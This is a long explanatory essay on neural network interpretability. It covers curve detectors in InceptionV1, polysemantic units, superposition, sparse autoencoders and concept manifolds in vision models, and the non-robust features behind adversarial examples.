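The researchers also chose the names and families themselves. They sorted the units by looking at their weights, optimised images and photographs that strongly activated them, and described some families as categories of convenience. They wrote whole articles about some units but spent only a few minutes on many others, so not every entry in the overview has as much support as the high-low frequency detectors.

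At least one family may be more than a label applied by the people who sorted the units. InceptionV1's fifth layer has four branches that compute their outputs separately. According to Dynamically Typed, the Circuits article *Branch Specialization* reports that all 30 curve-related units are in one of them. Training placed them there. But that branch has filters five positions wide, which suit curves better than narrow filters do, so the grouping could partly reflect filter size.

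### Are curve detectors really detecting curves?

Few researchers doubt that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain genuine detectors for ears or faces. The Circuits researchers chose curves for their most thorough study because curves fall between these two cases and are easy to draw artificially. They focused on ten units in the fifth layer, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels.

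*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for reading the units this way. Four concern what the units respond to, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) worked through these in detail in *Curve Detectors*. The other three concern the network's weights.

The simplest method is feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a unit. For some units, the resulting images contain curves even when the objective rewards variety. The search keeps only changes that raise the activation, so the curves appear because they excite the unit. This does not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, which usually activate it far less.

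The second argument therefore uses photographs. For a single unit, 3b:379, Cammarata sampled a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that rare strong responses were well represented. He then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. The categories separated clearly by activation, with good curves at the top and misoriented ones at the bottom.

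However, unit 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations are weak. The unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images with curves in the dataset. Cammarata and colleagues argued that counting images gives too much weight to responses near zero, so they weighted each activation by its size. If a unit outputs 1 on a hundred patches and 50 on two others, the two strong responses are about 2% of the responses but half of the total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

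That is a modest figure for a unit that is supposed to detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. To support this, they multiplied each input to the unit by its weight and optimised an image to show which inputs had mattered. Many of these images revealed faint curves in photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and the researchers suggested that the unit is better than a person at finding them.

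The method helps rule out the explanation that unit 3b:379 detects clocks. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, but the optimised images show that it responds to the clock's curve. They are weaker evidence that the other photographs contain curves, because an optimised image displays whatever the contributing fourth-layer units respond to. If an early curve detector responds to a texture by mistake, the optimised image will still show a curve there.

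The third argument does not depend on labels. The researchers drew curves of every orientation and a wide range of curvatures and measured the response to each. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations, as expected, because a tight arc turns through more angles than a shallow one. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

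They then replaced the curves with angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either arm lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms followed the curve as closely as straight lines can. The peak response rose each time the researchers rounded the corner further. So the units also respond to straight lines, but among shapes with suitable edges they respond more strongly to rounder ones. This is the best evidence of the four, because the researchers tested a specific alternative and controlled everything in the image.

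In the same experiment, changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Someone who knows that a unit detects curves can predict which of two clearly different drawings will activate it more, but not which of two nearly identical ones. Cammarata and colleagues called the detectors fragile and reported the same problem in second-layer edge detectors.

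The fourth argument is about how the curve units work as a family. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded more strongly. *Zoom In* describes the family as covering the full 360 degrees, though tests with drawn curves found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves in two separate orientations partly fill these gaps.

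The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, a preference that does not follow from the reading. Curve detectors in many networks share it. It may come from wheel spokes and clock-face markings, or be a side effect of how the network builds the units from earlier ones, but the researchers did not favour either explanation.

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves activate these units, and that anything else that activates them must be rare or have a weaker effect. They did not claim to have ruled out every secondary use.

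### Reading an algorithm from the weights

The remaining arguments concern how the network computes the curve detectors and how it uses them. The fourth layer has smaller, less exact curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these to each curve detector in the fifth layer. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around it are zero or slightly negative. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The fifth-layer detector in effect adds up small pieces of curve along an arc and subtracts pieces that bend the wrong way. When the preferred orientation changes, the pattern of weights rotates with it.

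The sixth argument is that units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in the next layer use the curve detectors in the expected way. The seventh comes from a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand according to this account. *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that the network's units approximate the original ones on drawn curves.

The method also works on a higher-level example. InceptionV1 has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and over three layers it keeps separate sets of units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each set inhibits the other. Some units then combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The network could have recognised both orientations more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, so Olah and colleagues were surprised to find such an orderly solution. In units for a head with a neck, the weights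 even require the head to be on the correct side.

The published grids simplify the connection between the fourth layer and the fifth-layer curve detectors. The network first reduces the number of units, then applies a ReLU, then applies the wide filter. The grids multiply the weights of the reduction and the filter together and ignore the ReLU. If an intermediate sum is −2 and its outgoing weight is 1, the combined weights pass on −2, while the real network passes on 0. The grids show the direction of each influence, but not the exact calculation.

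The researchers described the main connections to the curve detectors but acknowledged many smaller ones whose role they did not know. Together, a hundred unexplained weights of 0.05 can contribute as much as one explained weight of 5, if their inputs are equally active and push the output in the same direction. So even if the large weights form a readable pattern, they may not determine most of the output.

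Olah and colleagues answered the charge that such work is too qualitative to be science by pointing out that a claim about a circuit can be shown to be false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For a very small circuit, whether the claim is true is even a mathematical question. They accepted that this rigour requires much narrower claims, covering a dozen features rather than the whole network, and they only hoped that people could eventually build claims about the whole network from these.

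### The same features in other networks

A study of InceptionV1 is of little use for understanding other networks unless they share its features. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, close to their position in InceptionV1. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects also had possible examples.

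The researchers rightly called this evidence "anecdotal" in 2020. They had compared a few families by eye, and two features can look alike or respond to many of the same images without being the same. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would both respond to most photographs of dogs. The researchers wrote that proving the claim for circuits would require matching features across several layers and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. They later found the groups of fine-texture and coarse-texture units behind the high-low frequency detectors in three other networks. This is a partial example, across one pair of layers.

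Other laboratories had already found related units with methods from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested AlexNet with shapes that physiologists had used on area V4 of the monkey visual cortex, where cells respond to the curvature of an object's outline. AlexNet has units with similar tuning in all its layers, but the tuning survives when the shape moves only in the later layers. Entezari and Bair (2019) began with cells in the monkey cortex that respond to blur and looked for equivalents in AlexNet. They found a substantial number, and prominent among them were units that respond to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. These sound very much like high-low frequency detectors, and Entezari and Bair described them before the Circuits articles appeared, so the family is less likely to be a product of one group's methods.

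Researchers can also test this view by building the expected structure into a network and checking what it learns. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It developed versions of the curve, boundary and fur detectors found in InceptionV1, which the researchers counted as a successful prediction. The design required the rotated copies, so only the detectors' familiar shapes count as evidence. However, the network classified images very badly, and the researchers again judged the resemblance by eye.

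All these networks are convolutional classifiers from 2012 to 2016 or close relatives of them. They share a basic design and similar training images, so similar results across them are weak evidence about networks with different designs, such as vision transformers.

### Later does not always mean more complex

The Circuits articles themselves contain many exceptions to the order of edges first and objects last. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers and circle detectors of increasing size in many layers. Units that compare a coloured centre with a surround of the opposite colour are hardly more complex than first-layer units, but they keep appearing up to the seventh or eighth layer. The fifth layer contains both these units and early head detectors.

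The boundary between shapes and objects is also blurred. One sixth-layer unit, 4a:406, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with odd responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so it might be better to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. Cammarata and colleagues gave it as an example of how subjective a reading can be.

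Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), measured complexity instead of judging it. They trained ResNet50, a newer kind of classifier than InceptionV1, on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 directions from its last hidden layer, about five for every unit. For each direction they asked how early in the network its value was already available. At each layer ℓ they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of that layer's activations that predicts the direction's activation z. The information score I_ℓ is the amount by which the probe reduces uncertainty about z, compared with the best guess made without the image. The complexity of the feature is then

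K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_ℓ

with the sum running over n layers. Suppose the scores ran from 0 to 1 and there were four layers. A feature that scored 0.9 in all of them would have a complexity of 0.1. One that scored 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 would have a complexity of 0.75, because the information becomes available only near the end.

Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them to see what the features were. The simplest included sky, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people and to low-quality images were of intermediate complexity, and the most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

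Simple features can survive to the last layer because of how ResNet50 works. Each block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum:

f_ℓ₊₁ = f_ℓ + g(f_ℓ)

If the correction g doesn't change a feature, the feature reaches the next block as it was. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After the third block, the path that carries the input forward already held nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features emerged gradually, with contributions from both that path and g.

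The layer-by-layer view is right that complex features develop in stages, so a reader can follow the sequence. But the last hidden layer of ResNet50 is full of simple features that the network computed much earlier. Copying these features forward does not make them harder to understand, though it makes a unit's depth a poor guide to what it detects.

Simpler features also tended to matter more to the classification by the end of training. Fel and colleagues estimated each feature's importance from its average contribution to the class scores, and they found no such pattern after one pass through the training data. Among the most important 1% of features, complexity fell as training went on, possibly because the network learned shorter ways to compute them. Studying only the complex features, such as dog heads, would therefore miss much of what drives the classification.

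Fel and colleagues acknowledged that the measure assumes each layer presents a feature in a form a linear probe can detect. If an early layer holds the information in some other form, the feature will look more complex than it is. They thought the assumption was reasonable for a trained network but clearly false early in training, so the finding that important features become simpler is less secure than the other findings.

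The high rank of curves is also surprising because curve detectors appear in InceptionV1 from the third layer on. The two results need not conflict, since Fel and colleagues used the name "curves" for clusters of directions in the last hidden layer of a different network. A direction that people label "curve" there may depend on much more than the bend of a line.

### The units left over

The fifth-layer units that fit no simple description remain a problem for this view. So do units that respond to several unrelated things, which Olah and colleagues called a major challenge for their approach. The explanation of each layer relies on the explanation of the one before, so an unexplained unit leaves every later unit that depends on it partly unexplained.

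The work is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to study the curve detectors for a week but took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, from an optimised image and a set of photographs, and spent the months on the details. That may be true of curves, but critics trust this quick look less than any other part of the method, and researchers have done the detailed tests, which use artificial stimuli and examine the weights, for only a few families of features.

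A later paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), applies sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with few of them active at once. The paper reports additional curve detectors among these directions, at least some of which were missing from the well-studied family of single units. It also reports that some units nobody could interpret contribute to interpretable directions.

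## The view that readable features are directions, not units

Training a network does not require each unit to stand for one thing. The next layer takes a weighted sum of all the activations, so it can use a pattern that spans twenty units as easily as the output of a single one. Some researchers therefore think the unreadable units are the wrong thing to read, and look for readable directions instead.

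A direction in a layer is a list of weights v, one per unit. Its activation is the weighted sum v·h, where h is the list of the units' activations. A single unit is a direction too, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit. Everything the Circuits researchers found about curve detectors is therefore compatible with the view that many features are directions combining several units.

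Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* when it responds to several things that people regard as unrelated. "Feature Visualization" described one in InceptionV1 that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, an example quoted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Optimising an image to activate such a unit does not always show separately the things it responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that in fully connected layers, where every unit receives every activation from the layer before, optimisation often produced the same hybrid picture whatever image it started from. One merged a yellow dog with a bathtub.

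### Random directions

Doubts about units go back at least to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the strongest-activating images for single units with those for random directions. In both cases they looked for

x′ = arg max v·h(x)

where x runs over images that the network had not seen in training. For a single unit, v has one non-zero entry, while for a random direction every entry is random.

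On handwritten digits, the images that scored highest on one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those that scored highest on one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results were similar for AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning and that its individual units have no special role.

The researchers compared the directions informally, judging by eye whether the images furthest along each one belonged together. They looked only at those images, not at the rest of the range. Similar photographs produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the images furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction.

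Taken at face value, the result would also make it pointless to search for readable directions, because every direction would be equally readable. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that AlexNet's units match named concepts better than random rotations of them do. A plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it affects the units differently from other directions. Current supporters make a narrower claim than Szegedy and colleagues did. They think a layer has particular readable directions, which may or may not coincide with its units.

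### Features that add up

Most of this research assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*: a layer's activations are roughly a sum of directions, one for each property of the image, each multiplied by the strength of that property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

where ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in image x and wⱼ is its direction.

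Suppose a layer has two units, and ignore the ReLU for now. Fur has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a wheel has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A patch with fur of strength 3 and a wheel of strength 1 gives the units activations of 1.8 and 2.6. Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, and reading along them recovers the strengths exactly:

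- fur: 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 3
- wheel: −0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1

The features in this layer are cleanly separated, and they look mixed together only when the units are read one at a time. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways in which units can be polysemantic even though the layer has room for every feature. In the other two, the layer encodes features non-linearly or its representation has no separate features.

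### Three features in two units

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object can probably use many more features than any of its layers has units. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks store the extra features in *superposition*, giving them directions that are not at right angles, and that this is why so many units are polysemantic.

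Take three features, fur, wheel and window, and two units. The best the network can do is to space the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for a wheel and (−0.5, −0.87) for a window. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. (The two units themselves have no ReLU here, so they can output negative numbers.)

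| In the patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur, as read | Wheel, as read | Window, as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel, strength 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Window, strength 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur 1, wheel 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fur 1, wheel 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the directions overlap, each feature interferes with the readings of the others. When the patch contains only fur, the sums for wheel and window are −0.5 each, and the ReLU turns both into 0. All three readings are then exact, however strong the fur is.

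When two features are present, interference lowers readings that should be positive. Fur and a wheel of equal strength are both read at half strength. If the wheel is less than half as strong as the fur, its reading falls to zero. When all three features are equally strong, the activations are the same as for an empty patch, so later layers cannot distinguish the two.

In the example, the photographs that most strongly activate unit 1 would all show fur, and those for unit 2 would all show wheels. Both units would seem easy to interpret, but neither ever responds positively to a window, so someone who looked only at each unit's top photographs would not discover that the layer also represents windows.

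Some interference is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in a layer of m units, Shi and colleagues give the bound

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum runs over all pairs of different directions, counting each pair in both orders. For three features in two units the right-hand side is 1.5. The six ordered pairs in the example each contribute (−0.5)² = 0.25, which also makes 1.5, so no other arrangement has less total overlap.

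### Why rare features can share units

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features sharing one unit. If fur pushes the unit up by 1 and a wheel pushes it down by 1, the next layer reads a positive activation as fur and a negative one as a wheel. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the next layer reads both as absent.

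If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, sharing a unit gives an average squared error of 2p². If the unit represents only fur and the wheel is always assumed absent, the error is p. For features that appear in 5% of patches, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of ten. The errors are equal at p = 0.5, and for more common features the dedicated unit has the smaller error.

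This sharing depends on the ReLU. A linear readout, which only multiplies and adds, can recover at most half of each feature's variance from the shared unit, however rare the features are. More generally, Shi and colleagues report that a linear readout can recover every possible combination of features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the activations can do so with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

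Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse and uncorrelated features. In photographs, however, fur, ears and eyes tend to occur together, so these features would interfere with one another far more often than the probability p² suggests.

### Polysemantic by accident

Under superposition, units are polysemantic because the layer has more features to represent than units. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can also become polysemantic when the layer has enough units for every feature. The weights are random before training, so two features may by chance have their strongest connections to the same unit. Training then strengthens those connections, and the unit ends up representing both features.

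Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and has to represent only 100 features. The chance that two features start out on the same unit is 1 in 1,000, but there are 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs should share a unit. The layer would need almost 5,000 units to reduce the expected number to one. Some of this overlap may disappear during training, but even a layer with many spare units could end up with some polysemantic ones.

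Lecomte and colleagues support this with theory and experiments, and both causes could operate in the same network. A polysemantic unit is therefore not proof of superposition. This weakens the case for superposition more than the case for reading directions, because directions can separate two features that share a unit if the features affect the rest of the layer differently.

A third possibility is that some of these units only look polysemantic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary, and cites Nick Cammarata's (2026) argument that seemingly polysemantic units often detect one coherent pattern. The InceptionV1 unit that responded to both dog fur and a spoon is a mild example, since the spoon was similar to the fur in colour and texture. It is harder to think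 of a pattern that animal faces share with car bodies, but one may still exist.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The directions in the fur, wheel and window example are known in advance, but in a trained network researchers have to find them from the activations alone. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that networks overlay concepts linearly. If so, researchers could look for the directions with sparse coding, the method that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of photographs.

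The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a dictionary of directions. Apart from details of how they centre the data, Zhang and colleagues describe it with three equations:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first equation, the encoder, takes the activations h at one position in the image and computes an amount aᵢ for each direction in the dictionary. The second, the decoder, multiplies each direction (a column of W_dec) by its amount and adds the results to get ĥ, the rebuilt activations. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which combines the error in the rebuilt activations with a penalty on the total amount used. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer directions but increases the error.

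The penalty makes the dictionary line up with the features. In the example above, a wheel gives the two units activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary whose directions follow the units, positive and negative, rebuilds this with amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary that contains the wheel's direction rebuilds it with a single amount of 1, for a penalty of λ.

Training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every amount, so researchers either fix the lengths or include them in the penalty. The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small. If the true amount is 1, the loss for an estimate a is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. A common variant called Top-K avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest amounts, with k chosen in advance.

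Sparseness is an assumption about the network, and it can be wrong. Fur and a wheel, each at strength 1, together give the activations (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding these from the two correct directions incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but using a single direction that points at the combination incurs only λ. If the two features often occur together, training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the autoencoder learn "fur with wheel" as one feature.

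Neither low error nor good scores on the usual tests can rule this out. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that sparse autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a good network for testing the method because researchers already know so much about its units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers whose units the Circuits researchers had sorted into families. She used two to eight times as many directions as each layer had units, such as 256 directions for the 64 units of the second layer. To examine a direction, she sampled photographs from ten bands of activation, because looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading.

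Gorton repeated the drawn-curve tests on the dictionary directions. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in several of the gaps between them. The network had apparently already represented the curves in those gaps, using combinations of units that nobody had examined together.

She also looked at what became of the awkward units:

| Unit | What the unit responds to | Directions that contribute to it |
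|---|---|---|
| Second layer, 44 | Olah and colleagues could not categorise it | brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast, complex Gabor patterns |
| Fifth layer, 376 | boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, at the same angle |
| Fifth layer, 359 | curves in two very different orientations | a detector for each curve, plus one for both |

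The last row is the most informative because Gorton tested a possible explanation for it. She suspected that the leftover double-curve direction was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened, which fits her suspicion.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and says she did not try to show systematically that her examples were typical. She does not report how many directions people could read, and the only strict test in the paper uses drawn curves. The evidence is strong for curves, where she could vary the input exactly, and weaker for features she identified from photographs and optimised images.

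Her autoencoders must also have missed features that extend across branches. To save computing time, she trained on only one branch of the fourth layer and one of the fifth, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. In a later experiment on the whole fifth layer, no feature stayed entirely within the branch with the five-wide filters, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curve detectors were still disproportionately common among the concentrated features, in line with the earlier finding about curve units. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports cases of superposition across layers. If these are common, even training on a whole layer may miss some features.

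### A dictionary for a vision transformer

Researchers have since turned to newer image models. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, lists applications to vision transformers, to CLIP, which matches images with captions, and to the image generator SDXL, where people can use the directions to insert or remove objects.

In one of the largest studies, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The version they used represents each image patch with 768 numbers, and they built a dictionary of 32,000 directions for it, or about 42 per dimension. They limited each patch to about eight directions, which was enough to account for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

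Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn different directions in each training run, which makes it hard to say that they have found the network's own features. Fel and colleagues addressed this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the directions close to what the network produces and makes them more consistent between runs.

They then asked which directions matter for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. DINOv2 does not perform these tasks on its own, so they used linear readouts of its activations. Because a linear readout multiplies and adds, its output is a sum of contributions from the dictionary directions, and each direction's average contribution measures its importance.

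Classification drew on the widest range of directions, including "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. These features are easy to describe once somebody has mapped where they are active, but someone who looked only at whole photographs could easily mistakenly name them after that object. Outlining objects relied on border features, and estimating depth relied on three groups of cues of the kind that let people judge distance with one eye.

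This shows that the approach extends well beyond edges and curves in an old convolutional network, but not that all 32,000 directions are readable. A dictionary that accounts for 88% of the variance can still leave out something the network needs, because variance doesn't measure how much later layers depend on the activations.

### Features that are not lines

The linear representation hypothesis implies that a feature can only become stronger or weaker along its direction, without changing what it means. There are reasons to doubt this even for a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that making a layer's activations larger can switch later units on or off. If a later unit computes max(0, s − 2), where s is the feature's strength, it is off at strength 1 and on at strength 3, so the same direction has different effects at different strengths.

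A broader objection is that some properties have no natural direction. The orientation of a curve, for example, returns to where it started after a full turn. Suppose a layer represents an orientation of θ degrees by the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. No single direction describes this, since a direction pointing towards 0 degrees gives the same activation for 20 degrees and −20 degrees.

A sparse autoencoder will still rebuild the circle by dividing it into pieces. For a curve at 20 degrees, a dictionary with directions every 90 degrees needs amounts of 0.94 and 0.34, a total of 1.28. With directions every 45 degrees, it needs 0.60 and 0.48, a total of 1.08. With a direction at exactly 20 degrees, the total is 1. Because the sparsity penalty grows with this total, training favours finer divisions for as long as the dictionary has room.

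This suggests another way to understand the missing curve detectors. Gorton's tests show that her new directions respond to curves in the gaps. But these directions may be slices of one continuous feature, in which case InceptionV1 has no fixed number of curve detectors, and the count depends on how finely someone slices the feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, developed this objection in general form. A *manifold* here is a line or surface, possibly curved and usually of only a few dimensions, within the space of a layer's activations. They replaced each direction in the linear hypothesis with a manifold. The activations are then a sum of points, one on each of the few manifolds that apply to the input. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, their model reduces to the linear hypothesis.

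They distinguished three ways an autoencoder might represent a manifold. It can *capture* the whole manifold with a small fixed group of directions that are active together. It can *shatter* the manifold, giving each region its own direction. Or it can *dilute* the manifold across many directions that partly overlap and partly duplicate one another, which is the hardest to read.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a ring and colours arranged on a curved surface, with hue running around it. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer. In every case they averaged over, rebuilding such a shape, or manifold, took considerably more directions than the manifold has dimensions, so these autoencoders had diluted the manifolds.

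This would explain why autoencoders produce different results from one training run to the next, since a ring can be divided equally well in many ways. It would also explain why a single direction can be hard to read even if the group it belongs to is simple. However, Bhalla and colleagues tested a language model and artificial data, so their results show only what could happen in an image network.

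The evidence from DINOv2 is more direct. Some of Fel and colleagues' dictionary directions overlapped more than they would if the network had spread them out to minimise interference. Some pairs pointed opposite ways and seemed to mark two ends of one scale. Within a single image, the patch activations formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after Fel and colleagues removed the information about each patch's position. But neighbouring patches of a photograph usually look alike, so almost any encoding would produce some smoothness.

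Fel and colleagues suggested that a patch's activations are a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few typical examples. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, to "brown" among colours and to "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around such an example, and moving far enough in the direction of "rabbit" would leave that region rather than produce something more rabbit-like. The design of a transformer makes this plausible, because each of its attention heads, which pass information between patches, computes a weighted average, and the network adds these averages together. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and have so far found only indirect evidence for it.

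The critics here are mostly people who use sparse autoencoders themselves, and their response has been to change what they read, not to return to units. Bhalla and colleagues kept the ordinary dictionary but looked for groups of directions within it. They recorded whether each direction was active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) for many inputs, and fitted a model borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ bᵢ sᵢ )

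The first sum runs over pairs of directions, and bᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together beyond what the rest of the model explains, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A large value of either sign suggests that the two directions belong to the same manifold. For instance, detectors for upward and downward curves belong to one family, though they would rarely be active at the same spot.

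In the language model, this method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the directions themselves worked less well, because directions that divide up one manifold need not point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the grouping as a workaround, because a direction that belongs to several manifolds blurs the boundaries between groups, much as a polysemantic unit blurs the boundary between features.

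## The view that networks use patterns people do not recognise

Interpreting directions in a network's activation space instead of individual units helps only if the network's features correspond to something a person could recognise. Ordinary training does not favour such features. If a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels predicts "cat" as well as a pair of ears does, using it reduces the network's errors just as much.

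In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks depend heavily on patterns people do not recognise. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes work because they alter patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs, although people cannot see them. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws in the network.

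Ilyas and colleagues argued that the regularisation researchers use to remove noise from feature visualisations hides features the network relies on. If they are right, better methods will not make these features readable, because even a perfectly accurate picture of one would look like noise. In their view, as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

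### Useful and robust features

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change to each image:

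E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes below a certain size. A useful, non-robust feature clearly passes the first test but fails the second even with γ = 0.

For example, suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs in images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In cat photographs, each pixel is on average 0.005 brighter or darker than usual, in a fixed pattern, and in dog photographs the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so nobody could see the pattern. But adding up every pixel's difference from its usual brightness, with signs chosen to match the pattern, gives an average signal of 50 with a standard deviation of 25. A second feature is the brightness of the coat, which is on average 0.2 above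 the overall mean for one animal and 0.2 below it for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The small change that most misleads the network may alter each pixel by up to 0.01.

| Feature | Correlation with the label | After the worst small change |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over all pixels | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Brightness of the coat | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The invisible pattern is the better predictor, so a network trained in the ordinary way would use it. Anyone who knew the pattern could reverse its meaning by changing each pixel by 1% of the brightness range.

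These definitions do not depend on whether people can recognise a feature, so "non-robust" and "unrecognisable" are different properties, even if they often go together. For example, a thin, faint whisker is easy to name, but a small change can erase it. A broad mixture of textures might survive every small change and still have no name.

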